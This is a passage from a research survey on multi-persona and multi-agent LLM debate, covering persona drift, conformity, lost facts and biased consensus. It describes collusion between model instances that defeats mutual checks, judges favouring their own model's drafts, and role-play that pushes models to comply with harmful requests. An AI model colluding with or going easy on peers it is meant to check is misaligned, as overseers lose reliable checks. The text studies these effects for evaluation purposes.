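The researchers then asked each version whether it agreed with 360 statements, for instance that one should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The consequentialist version agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological version did the reverse. This happened even when the training examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The result for virtue ethics is less informative, since the original model already tended to agree with statements based on it. The subordinate version adopted its principles least clearly, partly because it often hedged.

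A few hundred examples on a narrow subject can give a model a recognizable ethical outlook. But the study did not test whether the model could apply that outlook to a hard case or defend it against an opponent, both of which are harder than agreeing with a statement. Each persona trained this way would also run with its own add-on to the shared weights, so a panel of them would no longer be a single model playing several roles.

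### What happens to personas in conversation

Discussion puts an assigned view under more pressure than a questionnaire does. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) had GPT-3.5 play groups of five people of different nationalities, who discussed survey questions on international affairs, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each persona answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers removed personas whose first answers didn't fit the survey results for their country, so the rest started in character.

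The table shows how often personas changed their private answers after a debate, and how many of those changes were to the group's answer.

| Position before the debate | Changed answer | Share of changes that matched the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 14.5% | 59.8% |
| Alone against four | 46.0% | 88.2% |
| One of two against three | 43.5% | 79.1% |
| All five differed | 74.4% | 69.7% |

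The first row is the baseline, where about one persona in seven changed its answer even though nobody in its group started with an opposing view. Some of the changes in the other rows must also be random, but a lone dissenter changed its answer three times as often as a member of a unanimous group.

In Baltaji and colleagues' study, personas in a minority of two conformed almost as often as lone dissenters. A single ally made more difference in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on people, where it greatly reduced the pressure to conform, and the more capable models that Wang and Koch tested also held their position better with one. In Baltaji and colleagues' study, the persona chosen to speak first sometimes changed its view before anyone else spoke, after learning only which nationalities would take part.

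A few personas lost their identity altogether. In one discussion, the Spanish persona began a message with "As the French agent". Such slips occurred about once in 200 messages when the personas were told to collaborate, and far less often when they were told to debate. In about 1% of cases, a persona's final answer matched neither its own first answer nor anything said in the discussion.

Baltaji and colleagues say in their abstract that telling personas to debate made them less constant. Most of their results show the opposite, since personas in debates impersonated others less, invented fewer answers, and changed their view less often when they spoke first. Later work, including *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), nonetheless repeats the abstract's claim.

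GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its personas had little more than a nationality. More detailed personas might keep their assigned views more often. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which measured conformity on reasoning tasks, reports that richer personas and prompts to reflect both showed promise in reducing it.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines conversations between two chatbots, each with its own instructions. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The experiments on the utilitarian boost were only slightly shorter, at six rounds.

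*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models in conversations on personal themes and found that the larger ones drifted more from their identities. Assigning a persona didn't reliably reduce the drift. All nine models are at least two years old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

*PICon* (2026) uses a method closer to an interrogation. It asks a persona linked questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, checks its factual claims against the real world, and repeats questions to see whether the answers change. None of the eight persona systems did well on all three tests. The study also questioned 63 people the same way, which is a sensible comparison because people forget and contradict themselves too.

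### Three explanations for drift

One explanation is that the model attends less to its instructions as a conversation grows. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were all equal, a persona description of 100 tokens would have 10% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 10,000. Real weights are far from equal, but Li and colleagues found that attention to the instructions still decays over long exchanges. They proposed a correction called split-softmax.

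Fading attention can't easily explain the changes in ADEPT, because the program repeated each persona's instructions before every turn. It should be a bigger problem in multi-persona prompting, where the character descriptions get further back in the text with every line.

A second explanation is that the model returns to its default character. Developers train chatbots to speak as a helpful AI assistant, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes the idea that a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. If so, a Kantian and a utilitarian played by the same model would both gradually turn back into the assistant.

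In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how close a model is to this default. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the models' internal activations for each role. These averages differed mainly along a scale from dramatic or fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. The ordinary assistant was close to the consultants' end.

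The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it acts as the ordinary assistant minus its average activation across the roles it played fully. A response's position along this axis shows how much the model is acting as its usual self. Lu and colleagues call movement away from the assistant "persona drift." It occurred mainly when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. With a panel of personas, the concern is the reverse, that they will drift from their assigned roles back toward the assistant.

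Some personas may not replace the assistant at all. Models told to be a lawyer or a software debugger often took on the task but still identified themselves as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. A panel of such professionals could therefore be largely the same assistant under different job titles.

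Stronger role play also carries a safety risk. The further a role moved a model from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The content of the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon complied more often. Lu and colleagues cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on ability tests, by limiting how far activations could move from the assistant persona. The same limit would presumably make it harder for a persona to dissent when assigned to do so.

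They also found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a response fell on the axis, but hardly predicted how far it had moved since the previous response. This doesn't fit a gradual drift, and what a persona has just read may matter more than how long the conversation has lasted.

The third explanation is that personas imitate the other speakers. A persona's instructions and its opponents' arguments are all part of the text the model continues. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that each opinion in a discussion influences the final answers roughly in proportion to how often it appears, because the model doesn't clearly separate its role from the surrounding conversation. The cases of impersonation support this, since they usually followed a message that mentioned the other nationality.

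### Telling drift from a change of mind

A persona can change its verdict without drifting from its role. Suppose in the nurse's case, the union representative first advises silence, and the legal adviser then points out that the hospital never disciplines staff for errors they report themselves. If that is true, it is in the colleague's interest to report the error first, so the representative should change its advice. It has drifted if it changes its advice only because two other personas said "report", or if it starts arguing on behalf of the patients.

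A persona might also make a concession, voting for the end of the shift as an acceptable compromise while still believing silence would be better for the colleague. Delegates in a moral parliament are supposed to make such concessions. Because a concession and a change of view can produce the same public vote, a private rating of each option is needed to tell them apart.

It is hard to tell whether ADEPT's consequentialist kept its assigned view. Lawsuits and public distrust are consequences, so a consequentialist can count them. But in the first debate the persona had already weighed the trauma to staff against the lives that rule 1 would save, and had judged the lives about six times as important. The scenario was the same in the second debate. The persona might have been responding to the legal adviser's argument or to the mood of the panel, or the numbers might have differed only because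 o3 was run again.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by recording each persona's private verdict, starting several fresh copies of the persona, and giving each copy something different to read before asking for a verdict again. The table shows what should happen for the union representative.

| What the persona reads | If good reasons change its verdict | If its instructions fade | If it imitates others |
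|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| The hospital's rule, with no speaker or vote attached | New verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| The other personas' verdicts without reasons | Same verdict | Same verdict | New verdict |
| Unrelated text as long as the debate | Same verdict | New verdict | Same verdict |

Copies that read nothing new would show how often the verdict changes by chance, as the unanimous groups did in Baltaji and colleagues' study. If the personas were returning to the model's default character, those with opposite views would all move towards the answer the model gives without a persona. Another group could read a bad argument for reporting, such as that the hospital's rule applies only on weekends and the error happened on a Tuesday. A persona that changes its verdict as readily for this argument as for the real rule is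 not responding to how good the reasons are.

Questioning the persona about a new case after the debate would also help. If the colleague's representative accepted reporting because of the hospital's rule, it should still oppose reporting at a hospital without one. If it recommends reporting there too, it has probably stopped speaking for the colleague.

Baltaji and colleagues came closest to this design by asking for private answers before and after the discussion, but they didn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of how many personas made them. Researchers using this design would also have to decide in advance which arguments should change a persona's mind. That is easy for a claim about hospital rules, which anyone can look up, but ethicists may disagree about which considerations should persuade a Kantian.

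## When agreement is not evidence: conformity, lost facts and collusion

Agreement among several voices supports a verdict only if some of them would have objected to a wrong one. Solo Performance Prompting nevertheless stops revising once the voices agree. Final scores can't show how a panel came to agree, so some researchers have traced when each voice changes its answer and what drops out of the discussion.

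### Four routes to the same verdict

Suppose three copies of a model advise the nurse, and all three end up recommending "report now". They could have reached this verdict in four ways:

1. A good argument. Two copies say "report now" and the third says "stay silent". One of the two points out that the bottles have confusing labels, so another nurse could make the same mistake. The third copy had overlooked this and changes its answer.
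2. Conformity. The first answers are the same, but the third copy changes its answer because it is outnumbered. It would have done so even if the others had given no reasons.
3. Random change. The third copy would have switched to "report now" if someone had simply asked it again, without showing it the other answers.
4. Shared bias. Training has made the model recommend official procedures in almost any situation, so all three copies say "report now" from the start and the discussion only repeats the point.

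The transcripts may look much the same whatever the cause of the agreement, because a copy can write a fluent justification for its answer. But how much the nurse should trust the verdict depends on the cause. A good argument gives the nurse a reason to check. If the dissenting copy merely conformed, its switch adds no evidence to the original vote of two to one. If it changed its answer at random, the model has in effect answered four times, three for reporting and one for silence. If the copies share a bias, their agreement is little more evidence than a single answer.

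According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), changes of position in an effective debate correlate with the validity of the arguments rather than with how confident the speakers sound or how often they agree. To check this, we need to know what each copy would have said under other conditions.

### Asking again without the peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, created such conditions for five copies of GPT-4o. They started with 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and followed up 1,040 on which the copies' first answers differed, which gave them 5,200 first answers to track. Each copy then answered again in three separate runs, starting from the same first answer each time. In one run, it received only a request to reconsider. In another, it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third, it saw their answers and reasoning.

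If a copy changes its answer without seeing its peers' responses, we can't attribute the change to them. If it keeps its answer when alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing only their answers, it didn't need an argument to switch. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. If it switches only when it can also read its peers' reasoning, the reasoning seems to have caused the switch.

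| What the copy did | Answers | Share of all | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when asked again alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Switched after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Switched only after seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
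| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

In the solitary run, 37% of the answers changed with no influence from peers. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in that run, 960 (29%) were cases of strict conformity.

Even that 29% may overstate conformity. A copy that changes its answer at random half the time could keep it in the solitary run and then change it in the run with peers, where the change would look like a response to them. GPT-4o's answers do vary between runs. On GPQA Diamond, repeated first answers to the same question disagreed in 22.4% of pairs, even at temperature zero. A second solitary run would show how many of the 3,277 answers were stable.

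The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Changes that depended on reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, which is the most discouraging result for debate. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but good arguments should have produced clearly more corrections than errors.

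A copy that changes its answer in response to an argument may have been persuaded by a bad one. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a wrong answer from one peer in 500 cases, chosen because the model seemed easy to mislead on those questions. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it came alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek V4 Flash was harder to mislead, and the generic text made it more resistant, but the false argument still raised its rate from 20.0% to 37.2%.

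Reading one another's reasoning did not make the copies more accurate as a group. Their majority vote was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both when they reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning, although the reading took 57% more tokens. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, copies working alone also did at least as well as copies that debated.

Without peers, models changed between 11.9% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 74.1% (Qwen3-Plus) of their answers, so researchers can't subtract a standard amount from the revision rates in other studies. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found high revision rates on Reddit dilemmas, but without a control of this kind, those rates could include many verdicts that would have changed anyway.

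Models seem to conform most when they have no way to check an answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four peers agreed on a wrong answer. The models then switched to it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone, and on 71.0% of such questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the models conformed less where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92.

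Moral verdicts are also hard to check, but the evidence on moral dilemmas is mixed. In Wang and Koch's experiment, three copies of a model argued against its first judgment. The more capable models abandoned that judgment in 41.5% of trials, and the less capable ones did so in 91.5%. Because the copies gave arguments, these figures reflect both conformity and persuasion.

### What a transcript can reveal

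Control runs take extra computation, and a reader who has only the transcript can't do them. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that need only the transcript. Each speaker's position gets a number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and a judge model rates the reasoning. "Responsiveness" is high when speakers move closer to the others' average position and justify the move well. "Influence asymmetry" is high when most moves go towards one speaker. "Balance" is low when disagreement disappears all at once. It is 0 if the spread of positions shrinks to nothing in one round, and 0.75 if it does so in four equal steps.

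Pitre and colleagues report that these measures match people's preferences among debates better than consensus or a judge model's overall score does. But they can't distinguish agreement based on a good argument from conformity. A speaker who gives in to the majority and writes a good justification counts as responsive. A panel that agrees at once because someone cites a decisive hospital rule gets the lowest possible score for balance. A low score is a reason to look at a debate more closely, but it doesn't show why the voices agreed.

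### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A panel may also agree because its members have stopped mentioning the facts that made the case hard. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this with 1,044 news stories and 710 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" on which human judges had disagreed. GPT-5 split each story into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgment. Each copy of a model then received some of the facts and was assigned a verdict of yes or no. The copies discussed the case for three rounds, and after each round a judge model listed the facts still present in their messages.

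The score is the number of facts on both the original list and the new one, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the copies start with ten critical facts between them and their latest messages contain six of those and no others, the score is 0.6. The table gives the scores after three rounds as percentages, both for when every copy read every other copy's messages and for when the copies passed messages along a chain.

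| Model | Moral cases, all connected | Moral cases, chain | News, all connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

In these figures, a fact counts as retained if any copy still mentions it. Individual copies kept far fewer of the critical facts they started with. In the connected moral discussions, they kept an average of 18.3% for GPT-4.1, 34.3% for Gemini and 38.8% for Qwen.

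Most of the loss seems to come from the interaction between copies. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 copies that wrote for three rounds without interacting lost 19.2% of the critical facts, while copies in a full discussion lost 67.8%. The facts that survived tended to be more abstract than those that were lost. In the nurse's case, a panel might keep the point that patient safety matters and drop the detail that the colleague is already on a warning.

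The range of verdicts narrowed at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured the range by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of copies holding each verdict. Four copies score 0.69 if they split two to two, 0.56 if they split three to one, and 0 if they agree. For GPT-4.1, entropy fell steadily over the rounds. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that copies of a small Llama model also converged, and did so more in longer debates, although nobody had told them to seek consensus.

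In the moral cases, the final majority matched the model's direct answer to the same question 66% to 76% of the time. The copies had started with assigned verdicts, so the discussion may have pulled them back towards the model's own preference. But with two possible verdicts, a coin toss would match about half the time, and some of the agreement above that level could come from the facts of the case.

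A model can leave a fact out of its message and still take it into account, so Wan and colleagues looked for signs of harm in two ways. GPT-5 judged that the facts still being mentioned gave a misleading picture in 64.5% of moral cases after three rounds, up from 31.0% after one. The researchers also chose clear-cut moral cases that a single copy of the model had judged correctly with all the facts, and found that groups got 19.2% of them wrong.

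That second comparison is biased against the groups. Choosing only cases that the single copy got right gives it a perfect score by design, and it might have missed some of them on another run. The copies in a group also started with only part of the evidence. A fairer test would give every copy all the facts and compare the group with a new run of the single copy.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

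Conformity can turn a weak shared bias into a strong one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this process with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each atom is like a small arrow that points up or down. Neighboring arrows tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. If the pull between neighbors is strong enough compared with the heat, nearly all the arrows point the same way, and a very weak outside field can decide which way.

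In Okawa's version, the arrows are copies of a language model, their directions are answers to a question with two options, and the heat is the sampling temperature. Let m be the average answer, which is 1 if every copy picks the option that the bias favors and −1 if every copy picks the other. In simplified form, the average in the next round is

m′ = tanh[(λzm + b)/T]

where λ is the pull of each peer, z is the number of peers a copy reads, b is the model's bias and T is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The threshold is at λz/T = 1.

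Suppose 55% of copies answer "report now" before they read one another's answers, which corresponds to b/T = 0.1. If λz/T is 0.5, the share slowly rises to about 60% and stops. If λz/T is 2, it rises to 65%, 80% and 93% in the next three rounds and ends at about 98%. These figures are for very large groups. In groups of three to ten, the change around the threshold is gradual.

Choi and colleagues' model of debate has no such threshold, because its copies respond to each answer in proportion to how many others give it, so the expected share of copies giving that answer stays the same. In Okawa's model, copies above the threshold respond more than proportionally to a small majority.

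Okawa tested the prediction on 11 models with two tasks that have no right answer, so any consistent preference counts as bias. In one, the copies chose between two symbols, such as O and I. In the other, they assigned sets of duties to a woman or a man, such as Jane or John. Okawa could strengthen a bias by making one answer's token more probable. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-unanimous agreement, and higher temperatures reduced the effect. With Llama 3.1 405B, the agreement grew within a few rounds, much as the equation predicted.

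The role of temperature is hard to interpret because, at a low temperature, copies with the same slight lean would agree even without reading one another. The equation also implies this, since m approaches 1 as T falls even if λ is zero. Growth in agreement over several rounds is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final level of agreement. Okawa's estimates of λ were also negative for the GPT models, meaning that they tended to move away from their peers, yet GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the models that reached a biased consensus, so something other than conformity must have contributed.

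Raising the temperature wouldn't improve the advice the nurse gets. If 55% of independent runs favor reporting, a vote will usually favor it too, as the debate does. But the nurse can see from a five-to-four vote that the case is close, which isn't visible when the panel is unanimous.

### Collusion and weakened checks

Collusion means coordination between instances that defeats the check they were meant to place on each other. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds that agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, to collude. If one persona approves another's bad advice because both made the same mistake separately, they have not colluded, though it can look as if they had.

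Suppose one persona drafts advice to stay silent, and an examiner persona approves it after they exchange messages. Two further tests could help explain the approval. In one, a fresh examiner receives the same draft without the messages. In the other, it receives an outsider's draft with a different, obvious fault.

| Explanation | Same draft, no messages | Outsider's obviously faulty draft |
|---|---|---|
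| Correlated error | Approves | Rejects |
| Excessive agreeableness | Approves | Approves |
| Collusion | Rejects | Rejects |

The last pattern wouldn't prove collusion, because the examiner might have believed a bad argument in the messages. A researcher would also have to show that the messages were used to arrange the approval rather than to argue for it.

The moral experiments by Keshmirian, by Zohny and by Wang and Koch did not include these tests. There seems to be no published case of collusion among personas of one model deliberating about a moral question. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of agents for collusion in cooperative work such as dividing up tasks, which is too different from moral deliberation to show whether such personas would collude.

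A more likely problem is that the examiner overrates its own model's writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines this self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favor its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. The comparison is needed because the difficulty of a question, rather than self-preference, may lead a judge to pick its own wrong answer.

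*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier findings that models' bias toward their own text is stronger in those better at recognizing it, and grows when a model refines its own drafts. Using a different but similar model as the examiner may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them. Debate can make the problem worse. Okawa found that when six copies of GPT-3.5 compared answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a low temperature, they quickly united in favor of GPT-3.5's.

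Labels saying whose position it is matter as well as style. In another of their experiments on moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch put a position in the prompt that the model had not chosen. GPT-4o came to prefer it to its original answer in 91% of trials when the prompt described it as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In five newer models, the gap between the "own answer" and "another AI" labels was smaller, at 5 to 27 percentage points. Code that presents a draft as "your previous answer" may therefore make the model less critical of it.

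The same model writes for every inner persona, so self-preference gives none of them an obvious advantage. Self-preference matters more when the examiner decides whether a draft is good enough or weighs it against an outside objection, such as one from the hospital's ethicist.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection against conformity is to collect votes before the personas read anything from one another. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models label items as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after a message in which six simulated peers gave the wrong label. Some items were everyday actions from the ETHICS dataset.

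Hussain and Nielbo tested several other remedies. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted a right answer from its peers when its own was wrong.

| Failure | Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading message reaches every voice | Count private first votes | Panel's false alarms: 21.6% with private votes, 100% after the message | Hu and Qu |
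| A wrong majority wins over a voice that was right | Report a correct dissent | Right answers lost on MMLU: 15.3% instead of 22.8% | Hussain and Nielbo |
| Nobody challenges the majority | Assign a dissenter | Right answers kept: +1.5 points; corrections accepted: −3.7 points | Hussain and Nielbo |
| A weak answer counts as much as a strong one | Weight answers by confidence | No gain measured; confidence differed only modestly between right and wrong answers | Hao and colleagues |
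| All voices drop the same facts | Use different models | Critical news facts kept: 59.8%, against 32.2% for GPT-4.1 copies | Wan and colleagues |

The private votes in the first row produced some false alarms, but the misleading message made the panel flag every harmless item, including all the acceptable actions in the ETHICS set. Even a message in which all the peers abstained doubled the false-alarm rate to 43.0%. The models were also much easier to push towards "unsafe" (75.3% of the time) than towards "safe" (16.8%). If larger models behave similarly, a panel advising the nurse could be easier to push towards blaming the colleague than towards excusing them.

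A panel that only votes privately loses whatever discussion might add, but the loss can be small. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a majority of the first answers was right on 76.2% of questions, about one percentage point below the result after discussion. A panel can also vote privately first, discuss the case, and report both results.

Reporting dissent helps most when the dissenter is right. The assigned dissenter in the table, a "devil's advocate", gave a second wrong answer, and its effect on right answers was small enough to be due to chance. In a moral discussion, nobody knows in advance which dissenter is right, so the safest policy is to record every objection. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) makes the case for this in its title. The final messages may also understate the remaining disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside models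 that had given in to a majority and found that they could still represent their original premise, although the trace was faint in Llama, which gave in most often.

In discussions run by Wan and colleagues, telling personas to be stubborn kept their verdicts more varied but hardly changed the share of facts that survived the discussion.

Instructions to resist pressure also make a model less willing to accept corrections. The strongest one that Hussain and Nielbo tested, a prompt to reflect, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. The prompt helps overall only if cases where a right model faces wrong peers are about twice as common as cases where a wrong model faces right peers. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they targeted the copies most likely to switch answers. Their prompt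 reduced both harmful and helpful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Weighting by confidence would need a better confidence signal than these models provide. Zhu and colleagues improved the signal by training against known answers, which moral questions lack. Sounding certain also doesn't make a copy more persuasive to the others. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, wrong peers persuaded models 18.6% of the time when they expressed certainty and 22.8% of the time when they stated the same answer plainly.

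The benefit of mixing models is smaller than it looks in the table. The mixed group consisted of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, but groups made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen copies kept more facts than the mixed group. The three kinds of same-model group averaged about 56% when all copies were connected, so most of the gain came from replacing GPT-4.1. Okawa found weaker biased consensus in mixed groups, but opposite biases would partly cancel out even without a discussion. The panel that flagged every harmless item in Hu and Qu's experiment already included models from five families. Mixing models also means giving up on improving one model by splitting it into personas.

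Only one of Hussain and Nielbo's remedies, reasoning step by step before answering, improved both sides of the trade-off, and only on some questions. In subjects such as mathematics, where models could work out the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no clear difference. The nurse's case involves both kinds of question. A persona that has the text of the hospital's written rule can work out whether it covers an error that harmed nobody, but it has no comparable way to check how much the colleague's job should count against the risk to the next patient.

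## Voices inside the reasoning of a single model

Developers set up the voices in panels and debates, but reasoning models may produce voices on their own. Kim and colleagues argue that these voices partly explain why such models reason well. If so, a model that thinks before it answers may already have some of the benefit of a panel, and adding personas might achieve little.

### Why training for right answers produces long traces

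In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Kim and colleagues ran a small version of this training with a reward of 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format, where each term is 0 or 1. An answer in the right format therefore earned 1 if it was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. The program never scored the reasoning itself, so the model could write anything that made correct answers more likely.

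Writing more helps a model because each new token depends on the text before it. In the arithmetic game Countdown, a model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. If it first tries (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 and submits the result, 23, it gets almost no reward. If it writes "No, that's 23" and keeps going, it may find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is 32. Training then reinforces both the solution and the "no", which can look to a reader like a second person interrupting.

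### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues collected reasoning traces for 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built on the same base models and told to write out their reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behavior in the traces. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of the reasoning models' traces contained each behavior more than once, after adjusting for the problem and trace length.

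| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | – | +29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The paper's list of significant differences for DeepSeek-R1 leaves out conflict, the behavior one would most expect in a debate.

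Gemini also divided each trace into voices and described each voice's personality and expertise. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from the published charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 voices per trace and the other models averaged 1.4. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices in the trace. One proposed alternatives, while another tried to preserve the original meaning and objected to adding "deep-seated".

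These results depend on how well Gemini identifies voices, so Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,196 human debates with two to eight speakers, after removing the speakers' names and merging each transcript into one block of text. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It matched 82% of the tokens to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its measure of how much the speakers' expertise varied correlated at 0.55 with a measure based on their biographies. The LessWrong essay notes that the personality scores have less support.

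This is a good test of whether the judge can separate voices that exist. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often the judge finds two voices in one person's writing. Someone solving a puzzle alone might also write "Wait, that can't be right", which the researchers' instructions give as an example of conflict between perspectives. Running the judge on notes from people thinking aloud alone would provide the missing control.

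The voices were more common on harder problems. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational behaviors and social roles together account for the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy, but in their statistical model these account for a little over 20% of it. Even that is a correlation, since something else a model learned may make it both produce these voices and succeed more often.

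### Strengthening one feature

To get more direct evidence, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it worked. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of patterns called features, with only a few of the many features active at once. Researchers identify what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

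The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The researchers picked feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realization such as "Oh!" About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversations. At each token, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + s·d

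Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction and s is the steering strength. On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model's accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at s = +10 and 23.8% at s = −10. All four conversational behaviors became more common with positive steering and less common with negative steering.

The feature clearly affects how well this model plays Countdown, but it may do so by making the model check its work. With positive steering, the model compared a result with the target 5.8 more times per trace on average, while shifts of perspective rose by 1.2 and conflicts by 1.1. Only the figures for shifts and conflicts are adjusted for trace length, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. In one example with negative steering, the model had to reach 75 and submitted (46 + 54)/2 + 77 − 27, which is 100. It could have caught this mistake by redoing the sum, without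 a second persona.

Kim and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the gain in accuracy came through checking, backtracking and similar strategies. Their calculation left out the conversational behaviors, so the remaining 78% is not evidence for personas either. In another comparison, strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than strengthening randomly chosen non-conversational features. Strengthening feature 30939 raised it by 27.7 points, so most of that feature's effect seems to come from something more specific than conversation in general.

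Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give another reason for caution. They studied features that are more active in reasoning text than in ordinary text, in six models including the distilled one that Kim and colleagues used. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary web text activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the setup. They examined 248 of the remaining features and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. Their criteria were strict, and they acknowledge that reasoning might be spread across many features.

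Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939, and Kim and colleagues call it a marker of surprise rather than a reasoning feature. But the warning still applies, because a feature can make a model write "wait" more often, and so change what it writes next, without representing reflection or a second speaker.

Kim and colleagues also found that steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. However, those two labels cover 64% of the autoencoder's features, so the result could partly reflect more varied wording. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, an active feature for frustration doesn't show that the model is representing a frustrated persona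 with a view of its own.

### Training on dialogue and on monologue

The training experiments are stronger evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. Kim and colleagues first trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model with no prior training as an assistant, to play Countdown. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning, although the model was not rewarded for them. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

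Before this training, the researchers gave some models correct solutions to imitate. One group's solutions were written as dialogues among two to four personas, while another group's solutions to the same problems were written in a single voice.

| Model and training step | After dialogue examples | After monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
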